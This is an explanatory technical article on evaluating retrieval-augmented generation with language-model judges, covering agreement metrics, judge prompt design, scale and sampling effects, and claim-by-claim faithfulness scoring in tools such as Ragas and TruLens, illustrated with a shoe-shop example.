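# Using language models to judge factual consistency, relevancy and bias in retrieval-augmented applications

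## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software in which the system fetches passages from a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Many developers now use a second language model, the judge, to score the answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and usually the retrieved passages, together with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score. This is cheap and fast, but whether the scores are meaningful depends on how closely they match the verdicts of careful human readers. Measuring that match takes more than counting how often the judge and the readers agree.

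### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, breaks the process into three steps. The system retrieves material relevant to the user's question, combines it with the question, and passes both to a language model, which writes the answer. Retrieval usually relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developers cut their documents into short chunks and embed each one ahead of time. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and picks the handful of chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. The simplest way to combine the chunks with the question is to paste them into the model's prompt. In one such system at the telecoms company Orange, described in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*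 (Brabant, 2026), a retriever picks five spans of text from 479 business documents in French, and GPT-3.5 writes the answer. The retrieved passages are called the context, and the model that answers from them is called the generator.

Suppose a shoe shop runs an assistant of this kind. A customer types, "Can I get my money back for sale shoes?" The retriever finds two sentences in the shop's returns policy: "Unworn items may be returned or exchanged within 30 days. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded." The generator replies: "No. Sale items can only be exchanged. You have 60 days, and the exchange is free."

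The first two sentences of the reply are right. The 60-day figure contradicts the passage, and the passage has no information on whether the exchange is free. The answer is fluent and sounds helpful, but a customer who trusts it may bring shoes back on day 45 and be refused.

### Shared words and human readers

Before evaluators used language models as judges, they mostly compared an answer with a human-written reference answer and counted the words the two had in common. Exact match gives 1 if the texts are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. ROUGE and BLEU, which come from summarisation and machine translation, count shared word sequences.

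*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives an example of how exact match and F1 can penalize a correct answer. The question is where the band One Direction are from, the reference is "London, England", and the model answers "One Direction are from London, England". Exact match is 0. Recall is 2/2 but precision is only 2/6, so F1 is 0.5. Of the 961 answers that human raters in that study called correct, only 22% passed exact match.

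Overlap metrics can also give a wrong answer a high score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about the number of episodes in a television season, where the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". ROUGE scores this answer fairly high because the rest of the wording matches. On 200 answers where ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, the same study found that agreement with human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge. Selecting only disputed answers widens the gap, because the two methods do equally well on answers where they agree.

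Some evidence favours the older word-overlap scores. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, found that overlap tracked human judgement surprisingly well on questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian regional facts, where many answers are names. Brabant found the same of METEOR, another overlap score, on Orange's business questions. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, plain recall averaged 0.85 on correct answers and 0.23 on incorrect ones, not far from the 0.89 and 0.13 of GPT-4 acting as judge. Counting overlapping words is a reasonable and nearly free option for short factual answers when a good reference is available.

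A live RAG application rarely has a reference answer, because customers ask whatever they like and nobody has written the ideal reply in advance. The scoring therefore has to be reference-free. One option is K-Precision, proposed in the 2023 study, which is the share of the answer's words that appear in the retrieved passage. The shoe shop's answer scores 6 words out of 16, and correcting the 60 to 30 raises that to 7 out of 16. The error that matters most to the customer thus changes the score by one word, as much as replacing "and" with "but" would. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) notes that overlap scores weigh all parts of a text alike, though a few words may carry most of the meaning.

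A person who has the policy open spots the 60 days at once, but human evaluation is slow and expensive. Libovický and colleagues needed 106 hours to evaluate their answers manually. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to crowdsource labels of whether summaries matched their source articles, but agreement between workers was too low to rely on. They point to earlier work that reached respectable agreement only with twelve labels per item. Worse, the old labels no longer apply when a developer changes the chunk size or the prompt, because the application produces new answers. Human labels are therefore more practical for checking the judge on a sample of answers than for everyday scoring.

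### Faithfulness, relevancy and bias

Faithfulness, also called groundedness, support or factual consistency, is the degree to which the context supports an answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the evaluation toolkit of the same name, defines an answer as faithful if one can infer its claims from the context. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses this definition, applying it claim by claim with a later version of the toolkit and GPT-5.1 as the judge.

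Correctness differs from faithfulness in that a correct answer is true whatever the context contains. Suppose the shop extended its deadline to 60 days last week and nobody updated the policy document. The answer "60 days" is then correct but unfaithful, and a judge that sees only the old passage will rate the outdated "30 days" higher. For summaries, Kryściński and colleagues similarly distinguished consistency checking, which compares a text with one source document that may itself be false, from fact-checking, which draws on all available knowledge. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a RAG competition whose organisers measured correctness with the help of a reference answer and faithfulness against the retrieved passages.

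*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways an answer can be unfaithful. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent something in the source, such as the shop's time limit when the answer gives it as 60 days. Extrinsic hallucinations add something the source doesn't contain, such as the free exchange. An extrinsic addition may be true, and the shop may really charge nothing, but over 90% of the extrinsic additions in the single-sentence news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied were false. Those summaries came from the much weaker models of 2020, so the figure is a poor guide to current generators, but the distinction is still useful.

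Some researchers use "faithfulness" in a different sense. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document, rather than answering from what it had already learned and attaching a document that fitted. A judge that reads only the finished answer and the cited passage can check whether the passage supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on it.

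Answer relevancy is the degree to which an answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true. "Yes, you will get a full refund" would be relevant to the customer's question, but false. Es and colleagues leave factuality out of this score and mark down answers that are incomplete or contain redundant information. What counts as redundant is partly a matter of taste. The customer didn't ask about deadlines, yet most human shop assistants would mention one. Even with a rule that an answer should contain only what the question asks for, the annotators in *CUS-QA* agreed less about relevance than about correctness (an average Cohen's kappa, defined below, of 0.70 against 0.84). Context relevance is a related score for the retriever, and measures how far the retrieved passages bear on the question.

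Output bias is unfair or slanted treatment of people, groups or political positions in an answer. The shoe shop's reply shows none, but it would if the assistant warned customers with foreign-sounding names about refund fraud before giving them the same policy. The policy part of that reply could still be entirely faithful and relevant, so bias needs its own score.

Judge bias is a systematic error in the judge's scores. It need not involve social groups or politics; a judge that is neutral between political parties could still prefer longer answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions several kinds from earlier research, including favouring an answer for its position in the prompt, for its length, or because the judge's own model wrote it.

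### From entailment checks to prompted judges

The practice grew out of research on summarisation. Around 2019, researchers began to treat consistency as a question of entailment, or whether one text follows from another. Kryściński and colleagues took sentences from news articles, corrupted some by swapping a name or number or adding a negation, and trained a small model to tell which sentences still matched the article. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE scores did.

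Prompted language models came into use as judges in 2023. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, prompted to reason step by step and not trained on the task, beat an earlier entailment method on three test sets by 1.0 to 3.9 points. A few months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of open-ended chat. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans.

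### Four measures of agreement

What a figure like 85% is worth depends on how high a judge could score without looking at the answers at all. Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

Suppose human readers check 100 of the shop's answers and call 90 of them supported. A judge that calls all 100 supported agrees with the humans on 90, so its raw agreement is 90%, even though it missed every bad answer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the label sets people use to test judges are typically lopsided, as in this example.

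Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates. It equals the product of their rates of "supported" plus the product of their rates of "unsupported". In the shop's case $p_e = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so $\kappa = (0.9 - 0.9)/(1 - 0.9) = 0$.

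Balanced accuracy takes the human labels as the truth and averages the judge's accuracy on the two kinds of answer:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported answers the judge accepts}}{\text{all supported answers}} + \frac{\text{unsupported answers the judge rejects}}{\text{all unsupported answers}}\right)$$

For the judge that accepts everything, this is $\frac{1}{2}(90/90 + 0/10)$, or 50%, no better than random guessing. Suppose a second judge catches 8 of the 10 unsupported answers but wrongly rejects 12 of the 90 supported ones.

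| | Accepts all 100 | Catches 8 of 10, wrongly rejects 12 of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |

By raw agreement, the useless judge wins.

Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy to kappa, partly because kappa shifts with the mix of cases. Give the working judge a test set in which half the answers are unsupported, keep its error rates exactly as they were, and its kappa climbs from 0.46 to 0.67 while its balanced accuracy stays at 83%. Their main argument concerns comparisons between generators. Let $x$ be the true share of unsupported answers. The judge flags a share TPR of those, and by mistake a share FPR of the supported ones, so the share it flags overall is

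$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

If two generators differ in $x$ by $\Delta x$, the difference measured by the judge will be $\Delta y = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \cdot \Delta x$, where $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ equals $2\,\text{BA} - 1$. For the working judge that factor is $0.80 - 0.13 = 0.67$, so a true gap of ten points is measured as 6.7 points. For the judge that accepts everything the factor is zero, so all generators get the same score.

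In one real case, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses broke a safety rule. Plain accuracy favoured a judge that caught 57% of the violations over one that caught 76%, while balanced accuracy reversed the order. Balanced accuracy seems the better measure for comparing models. A business that blocks every answer its judge flags might reasonably care more about false alarms, and would then need separate rates for false alarms and missed violations.

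Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That is reasonable, but human labels of faithfulness are sometimes disputed, and kappa can also measure agreement between two people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges' kappas with the ten pairwise kappas among five human experts. A judge whose kappa falls within that range agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Where the scores form a scale, such as 1 to 5, the same study uses a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

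All of these measures compare labels on single answers. A developer choosing between several generators may care only about which one comes out on top, and for that the usual measure is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of the $n$ systems and count the pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). With no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. If humans find 90%, 84%, 80% and 71% of four generators' answers supported, and the judge reports 97%, 93%, 94% and 88%, then five of the six pairs match and $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$, even though every one of the judge's figures is too high. This happens in practice. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which compared many sets of machine-made labels for search results, found that most of them ranked the systems much as humans did, with tau generally above 0.85, while their kappas varied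 a good deal more.

Many studies instead report a correlation coefficient between judge scores and human scores, which Brabant warns can be misleading. A metric that measured only question difficulty would correlate with human scores, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would give every system identical marks. Brabant suspects a similar effect in the Orange data, where a metric meant to assess retrieval alone correlated at close to 0.7 with human ratings of the final answers. Because the test included only one RAG system, there is no way to tell whether question difficulty explains the correlation, and Brabant advises including at least two systems.

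## How a judge prompt is built and its reply turned into a score

Kappa, balanced accuracy and Kendall's tau are all calculated from finished scores. To produce a score, a developer writes a prompt, the judge replies in text, and a script extracts a number or label from the reply. Each step can change the score even when the answer being judged stays the same.

### The parts of a judge prompt

A faithfulness prompt for the shoe shop might read:

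> You are an impartial checker of customer-service answers. Decide whether the policy extract supports the answer. Ignore style, and ignore anything you know about other shops. Give 5 if the extract supports every statement, 3 if it supports the main point but not every detail, and 1 if it does not support the main point. First explain your reasoning in two or three sentences. Then write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5, with nothing after it.
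>
> Question: [...] Policy extract: [...] Answer: [...]

The first sentence gives the judge a role, and the second states the criterion. The descriptions of scores 5, 3 and 1 are the rubric. The rest of the prompt specifies whether the reasoning or the verdict comes first, sets the output format, and provides the texts to compare. Many prompts also include a few answers that someone has already scored.

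General-purpose prompts often cover too many criteria at once. In a typical one, printed in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the judge rates helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail with a single number from 1 to 10. A 6 could mean that the answer is irrelevant or that it is inaccurate. The judge in *Taming Variability* (2025) also returns one number, but with fixed weights: 0.60 for correctness, 0.20 for faithfulness, 0.15 for completeness and 0.05 for clarity. An answer with no support in the context could still get 80 out of 100. Scoring one criterion per call avoids this problem but requires more calls.

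The judge's inputs matter just as much. *Taming Variability* gives its judge only the answer's first sentence or its marked final answer, cut to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), to keep long answers from gaining an advantage. The first sentence of the shoe shop's reply is "No.", so that judge's input would omit the 60 days.

Prompts differ on whether the explanation comes before the score. Mistral AI's *Evaluating RAG with LLM as a Judge* (2025) puts it first, while the prompts in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) put the score first, followed by a brief justification. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score can't have influenced it. Such an explanation may still help a developer find mistakes, but it doesn't show how the judge arrived at the score. Putting the explanation first seems the better default, although it doesn't always bring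 a measurable benefit. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried adding step-by-step reasoning and, separately, scored examples to prompts for judging summaries. Neither made the judges more consistent or brought them closer to human labels. Two of the three judges were reasoning models, which already work through a problem before replying.

### Yes or no, a label, a rating or a choice

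A yes-or-no judge would presumably reject the shop's reply because of the 60 days and the free exchange. Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to count and to compare with human labels, but a developer who sees only the verdict can't tell this reply from one that promised a full refund.

Graded labels keep some of the detail. With "supported", "contradicted" and "not in the source", the judge can separate the 60 days from the free exchange. Adding a third label reduced consistency only slightly in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications. Across 39,698 response-criterion pairs, nine language-model judgments agreed pairwise 94.1% of the time with two labels and 92.3% with a third label that separated contradictions from other failures.

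Rating scales appear to offer more levels than judges use. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 model answers in five formats, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The spread of scores on the 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as on a 1–5 scale. With yes-or-no verdicts, answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of the questions, which makes it hard for a developer to pick the best of several answers. But when Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on the answers the judges had selected, they detected no difference in model quality between formats.

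The remaining option is to show the judge two answers and have it choose, which breaks many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate ratings left 67% of answer pairs with identical scores, and a direct choice recovered much of the lost signal. However, a choice doesn't show how good either answer is, so the winner may still be bad. It can also suggest a difference where there is hardly any. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of deliberately close answers. The judges often had a consistent favourite, yet their own average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Choices also depend on which answer comes first, which a later section covers.

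Yes-or-no verdicts or three labels are probably enough for tracking a live application, because the developer averages over many answers. A direct choice between two answers suits a comparison of two versions of the application.

### G-Eval and probability-weighted scores

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tried to get finer scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The developer writes only the task and the criterion, such as a definition of coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The model then writes the evaluation steps, such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it, and assigning a score. The final prompt contains the task, the criterion, these steps, the article and summary, and a form with a blank for the score and an instruction to give scores only. Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, but they are general instructions, and the judge writes no reasoning about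 the particular summary before scoring it.

The third element deals with clustered ratings. Liu and colleagues noticed that one digit, such as 3, often dominated the scores, and that the models returned whole numbers even when told to use decimals. Before a model writes a rating, however, it has assigned a probability to each possible one. G-Eval uses them all:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

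where $s_i$ is a rating on the scale and $p(s_i)$ its probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The likeliest reply is a plain 4, but the weighted score is

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.1$$

A second answer with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would also most likely get a 4, and its weighted score is 3.9.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them roughly from the frequency of each rating in 20 sampled replies. In the example, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.16, which is large enough to often hide the difference between 4.1 and 3.9.

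On human ratings of news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings) of 0.514. This fell to 0.502 without the probabilities and to 0.500 without the model-written steps. Weighting by the probabilities helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. For consistency with the source article, the quality closest to faithfulness, removing the written description of the criterion caused the largest drop, from 0.507 to 0.421. A developer with limited time would probably gain the most from defining the criterion.

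The version without probabilities looked better on Kendall's tau, 0.446 against 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which the weighted scores mostly lack. Gondara and colleagues ran into the same problem. Yes-or-no scoring ranked first of their five formats under tau-b, which discounts ties, but last under tau-a, which doesn't.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) extends a related idea, using the probability of the word "yes" as the score. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 then give different scores, although the plain verdict would be "yes" in both cases.

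### Changes of wording and scale

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge AI agents' calls to software tools. In its tests, replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered the judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Smaller edits, such as removing an instruction to start from a perfect score, changed agreement by 1 to 5 points. Both results are from one judge, Qwen3-32B, scoring one generator. With a different pair of models, the size of the effect changed, and on hard queries its direction sometimes changed too, so a longer prompt is not always better.

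Rewording a judge prompt can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts and ran each 20 times on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in a quarter of the cases. That figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the cases were deliberately close calls and the judges were small. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reversed the order of a rubric's criteria and paraphrased the rubric. Results shifted more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric than for a method that first turned it into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

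The largest test of scales is by Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. Five 2026 models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales, which varied in length (3 to 21 points), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they included negative numbers. Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range of 0 to 1, with $r$ the raw score and $a$ and $b$ the ends of the scale:

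$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average. With the score range divided into equal thirds, such a change put roughly 20% of texts in a different third. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

Some of the movement must come from rounding, because a 3-point scale without decimals can only express 0, 0.5 and 1. But rounding can't explain most of it, because switching between decimals and whole numbers still moved about 18% of texts to another third on 21-point scales, where rounding hardly matters. Ordinary run-to-run variation presumably accounts for part of the rest.

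Toxicity was the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", but 0 is the midpoint and converts to 0.5, or moderately toxic. For toxicity, Jo and colleagues advise starting the scale at the absence of the quality and avoiding negative numbers. That seems sensible for faithfulness too, since it also runs from none to complete.

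It is less clear whether any one scale is best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average model score, which is 1 if the two match exactly, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. However, 0–10 did best on open-ended chat answers, and each task had only 25 items. The stronger finding comes from a much larger set rated by the models. The same model's scores on different scales matched well for toxicity (0.95) but less well for chat answers (0.74), so a developer who moves from 1–5 to 0–10 can't just convert the old pass mark.

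### Repeated runs of the same prompt

A language model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has assigned. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most likely token, and at 0 it should always pick that token. The earlier judge assigned probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, so at temperature 1, two runs would give the same rating 38% of the time ($0.2^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2$).

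Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge whether summaries were consistent with their articles, running each model three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts accuracy, but the losses were no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

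Newer judges give more consistent scores across repeated calls. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports self-agreement of 0.886 to 0.969, on a version of kappa for several raters, for GPT-5.4, its two smaller versions and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. That is too high for voting to add much. A single call agreed with human raters at a kappa of only 0.56 to 0.75, so the judges were mostly repeating the same mistakes from call to call.

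*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar result with 11 LLM judges scoring student essays. Setting the temperature to 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats, and lowering it to 0 barely changed how strict each judge was on average. Averaging repeated scores from a biased judge reduces the random variation but doesn't remove the bias.

Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices between runs at that setting, though another model changed none. Such changes come partly from randomness in the software that runs the model. This randomness produces tiny numerical differences, which can change a verdict when two options have nearly equal probability.

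A judge can score the same answer differently each time it runs, which matters more for decisions about single answers than for averages. *ListQA* (2026) rescored 9,045 answers from each of three generators five times at temperature 0.7. No generator's average moved by more than 0.0017, though between 10% and 14% of individual answers got different scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran the faithfulness metric from the Ragas toolkit ten times on 200 answers, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The typical standard deviation for one answer was 0.043 on a scale of 0 to 1, and replacing the judge with another model caused a larger spread. With this much variation, an application that blocks every answer scoring below 0.8 will sometimes block an answer on one run and allow it on another.

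Verdicts are less consistent when the choice is close. Over 50 repeats, Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on one question. The order of the two answers varied at random between repeats, so not all of this variation is noise. It took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

### Replies without a usable score

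Some replies contain no score, or give it in a form that the script misreads. A judge may refuse to answer, or reach its length limit partway through the explanation. Suppose the shoe shop's judge ignores the format and writes, "Score: 2, because the policy allows 30 days and not 60." A script that takes the last number in the reply will record 60. Label codes can cause errors that are harder to notice. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, 0 stands for "correct", so anyone who assumes that higher is better will interpret the results backwards.

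Mistral AI recommends structured outputs, a feature that makes the model fill in named fields defined by the developer, here an explanation and a score. This prevents most parsing problems but doesn't ensure that the score is sensible. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) screens out judges that fail to produce a readable format before testing whether their verdicts are right.

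What remains is the question of what to do with the gaps. Many scripts simply drop them and average the rest. Suppose the judge returns readable verdicts on 90 of the shop's 100 answers and accepts 81. The dashboard shows 90%. If the ten missing answers were all unsupported, the true acceptance rate would be 81%, and if all were supported, 91%. With $n$ answers, $k$ accepted and $m$ missing, it must lie between

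$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k + m}{n}$$

Missing scores are unlikely to be random, since long or muddled answers are probably harder to judge. If the judge regularly fails to score a generator's worst answers, that generator will look better than one whose worst answers get low scores. Reports should give the number of missing scores next to every average. Two systems are best compared on the questions for which both have scores, with the failures counted separately.

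A default score can be more misleading than a missing one because it goes unnoticed. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, an evaluation library whose faithfulness metric checks for claims that contradict the context. Systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the generator without retrieved passages scored 0.978 because it had no context to contradict.

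### Tuning a prompt against labels: TruLens

A developer with enough human labels can use them to optimise the prompt. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* describes doing this for TruLens, an open-source toolkit with GPT-4o as its default judge. The groundedness prompt, which scores faithfulness from 0 to 3, was too lenient. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 labelled datasets, its precision was 0.62, meaning only 62% of the statements it accepted were supported. Its recall, the share of supported statements it accepted, was 0.88.

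Snowflake first looked for a dataset on which the judge made this error consistently, and picked RAGTruth, where precision was 0.57. It then had GPT-4o write a loss function, a formula that turns the judge's mistakes into one number, with extra weight on wrongly accepted statements. An optimiser called TextGrad used that number to revise the prompt, by having a language model criticise the judge's output and suggest changes to the wording. After 15 rounds, TextGrad had added two sentences. One warned against false positives and reserved high scores for statements with clear supporting evidence. The other worked against the first by telling the judge to consider indirect or implicit evidence.

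| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original groundedness prompt | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Tuned groundedness prompt | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

F1 here combines the judge's precision and recall on labelled statements. On 11,000 examples not used for tuning, wrongly accepted statements fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while wrongly rejected ones rose from 561 to 624. Snowflake reports results only for the two sentences together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

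The choice of training examples was critical. TextGrad did not work well when run on the whole collection or a random sample of it, and Snowflake suspects that mixing different kinds of errors leads to contradictory criticisms. Another optimiser, DSPy, added scored examples to the prompt, but these did not seem to generalise to new inputs.

The other two TruLens judges improved less. For context relevance, precision rose from 0.47 to 0.51 and recall fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The answer-relevance judge rejected too many good answers, the opposite of the groundedness judge's fault. Adding a sentence to its prompt that warned against false negatives raised recall from 0.61 to 0.66 and lowered precision from 1.00 to 0.99. Precision was near perfect because the test was easy, with answers to other questions serving as the irrelevant answers.

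## Scoring factual consistency claim by claim

If a judge gives the shoe shop's reply 2 out of 5 for faithfulness, the developer still has to work out which claims lowered the score. Many evaluation tools avoid this by checking each claim separately. A language model splits the answer into short claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages, and the score is the share of claims that pass. The developer can then see which claims failed, but the score depends on how the model split the answer.

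### The Ragas procedure

Ragas uses two prompts. The first contains the question and the answer but not the context, and asks for one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. In version 0.3 of the toolkit that Es and colleagues created, this prompt also forbids pronouns, so that each statement makes sense by itself. The model needs the question because an answer like "No" means nothing without it. For the shop's reply, it might return:

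1. Customers cannot get their money back for sale shoes.
2. Sale items can only be exchanged.
3. Customers have 60 days to exchange sale items.
4. Exchanging sale items is free.

The second prompt contains the context and the four statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, Yes or No, on whether the context supports it. Statements 1 and 2 pass. Statement 3, which contradicts the returns policy, and statement 4, which the policy doesn't cover, both fail. With $S$ the set of statements and $V$ the supported ones, the score that Es and colleagues define is

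$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

A claim that the passage contradicts gets the same score as one it doesn't mention. In the version 0.3 prompt's scored example about a computer science student, "majoring in Biology" and "has a part-time job" both get 0, although the passage contradicts only the first. The judge may still draw modest inferences. In the same example, the claim that the student is dedicated counts as supported because he often works late in the library.

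The current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, keeps this formula. Developers can also use a small, free classifier instead of a language model for the second step. According to Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics*, they can replace both prompts, and a prompt suited to the application can make a metric 10–20% more accurate, though the guide reports no experiment to support that figure. Because developers can make these changes, two teams that both report a "Ragas faithfulness of 0.8" may have measured rather different things.

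### Different splits of one answer

The instruction to write "one or more" statements per sentence leaves the number of claims open. Statements 1 and 2 have nearly the same meaning, so another model might reasonably merge them. It might also keep the reply's last sentence as one statement, since that sentence mentions the 60 days and the free exchange together.

| Split of the shop's reply | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
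|---|---|---|---|
| Statements 1 and 2 merged | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Four separate statements | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Statements 3 and 4 merged | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The shop's reply and the verdicts on its content are the same in every row. With a pass mark of 0.6, the reply passes or fails depending on where the model divided it into claims.

Methods for splitting an answer into claims can disagree widely on the number of claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran three splitting methods on the same 200 long GPT-4 answers. Two of them, RefChecker and VeriScore, produced 5,198 and 10,686 claims respectively. On 157 ChatGPT-written biographies, their counts were much closer, at 3,253 and 3,567, and the choice of method hardly affected the final scores. When the same large Qwen model did both the splitting and the checking, both methods' scores correlated with human scores at 0.88 to 0.89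 and differed from them by 0.08 to 0.09 on average. A biography yields more than 20 claims, so one oddly split claim has little effect on its score. The effect is larger in an answer with only three or four claims, and customer-service answers are often that short.

### FActScore and its successors

Evaluators were scoring texts in small pieces long before language models could do it. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the Pyramid method of 2004, which broke summaries into minimal units of content. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) automated the process. A language model splits a generated biography into "atomic facts", each a short sentence with one piece of information, and the score is the proportion that Wikipedia supports. The arithmetic is the same as in Ragas, but FActScore checks claims against a trusted source, regardless of what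 text the generator was given, so it measures something closer to correctness than to faithfulness.

Sentences are easier to extract than claims, but they often mix true and false claims. If the shop's assistant wrote "Sale items can be exchanged, and the exchange is free", a sentence-level check would reject the whole sentence even if only one of its two claims were false. Martin and colleagues point out that such checks favour unnatural texts made of short sentences with one claim each.

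Researchers still disagree about how small each claim should be. For example, a sentence might give France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, not counting the overseas departments. RefChecker splits this into three subject-relation-object triples, for the population, the year and the exclusion, while VeriScore keeps it as a single claim. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore's claim fails and the score is 0, while RefChecker still counts two of its three triples as correct. But RefChecker's population triple has no date, so a checker can't properly verify it.

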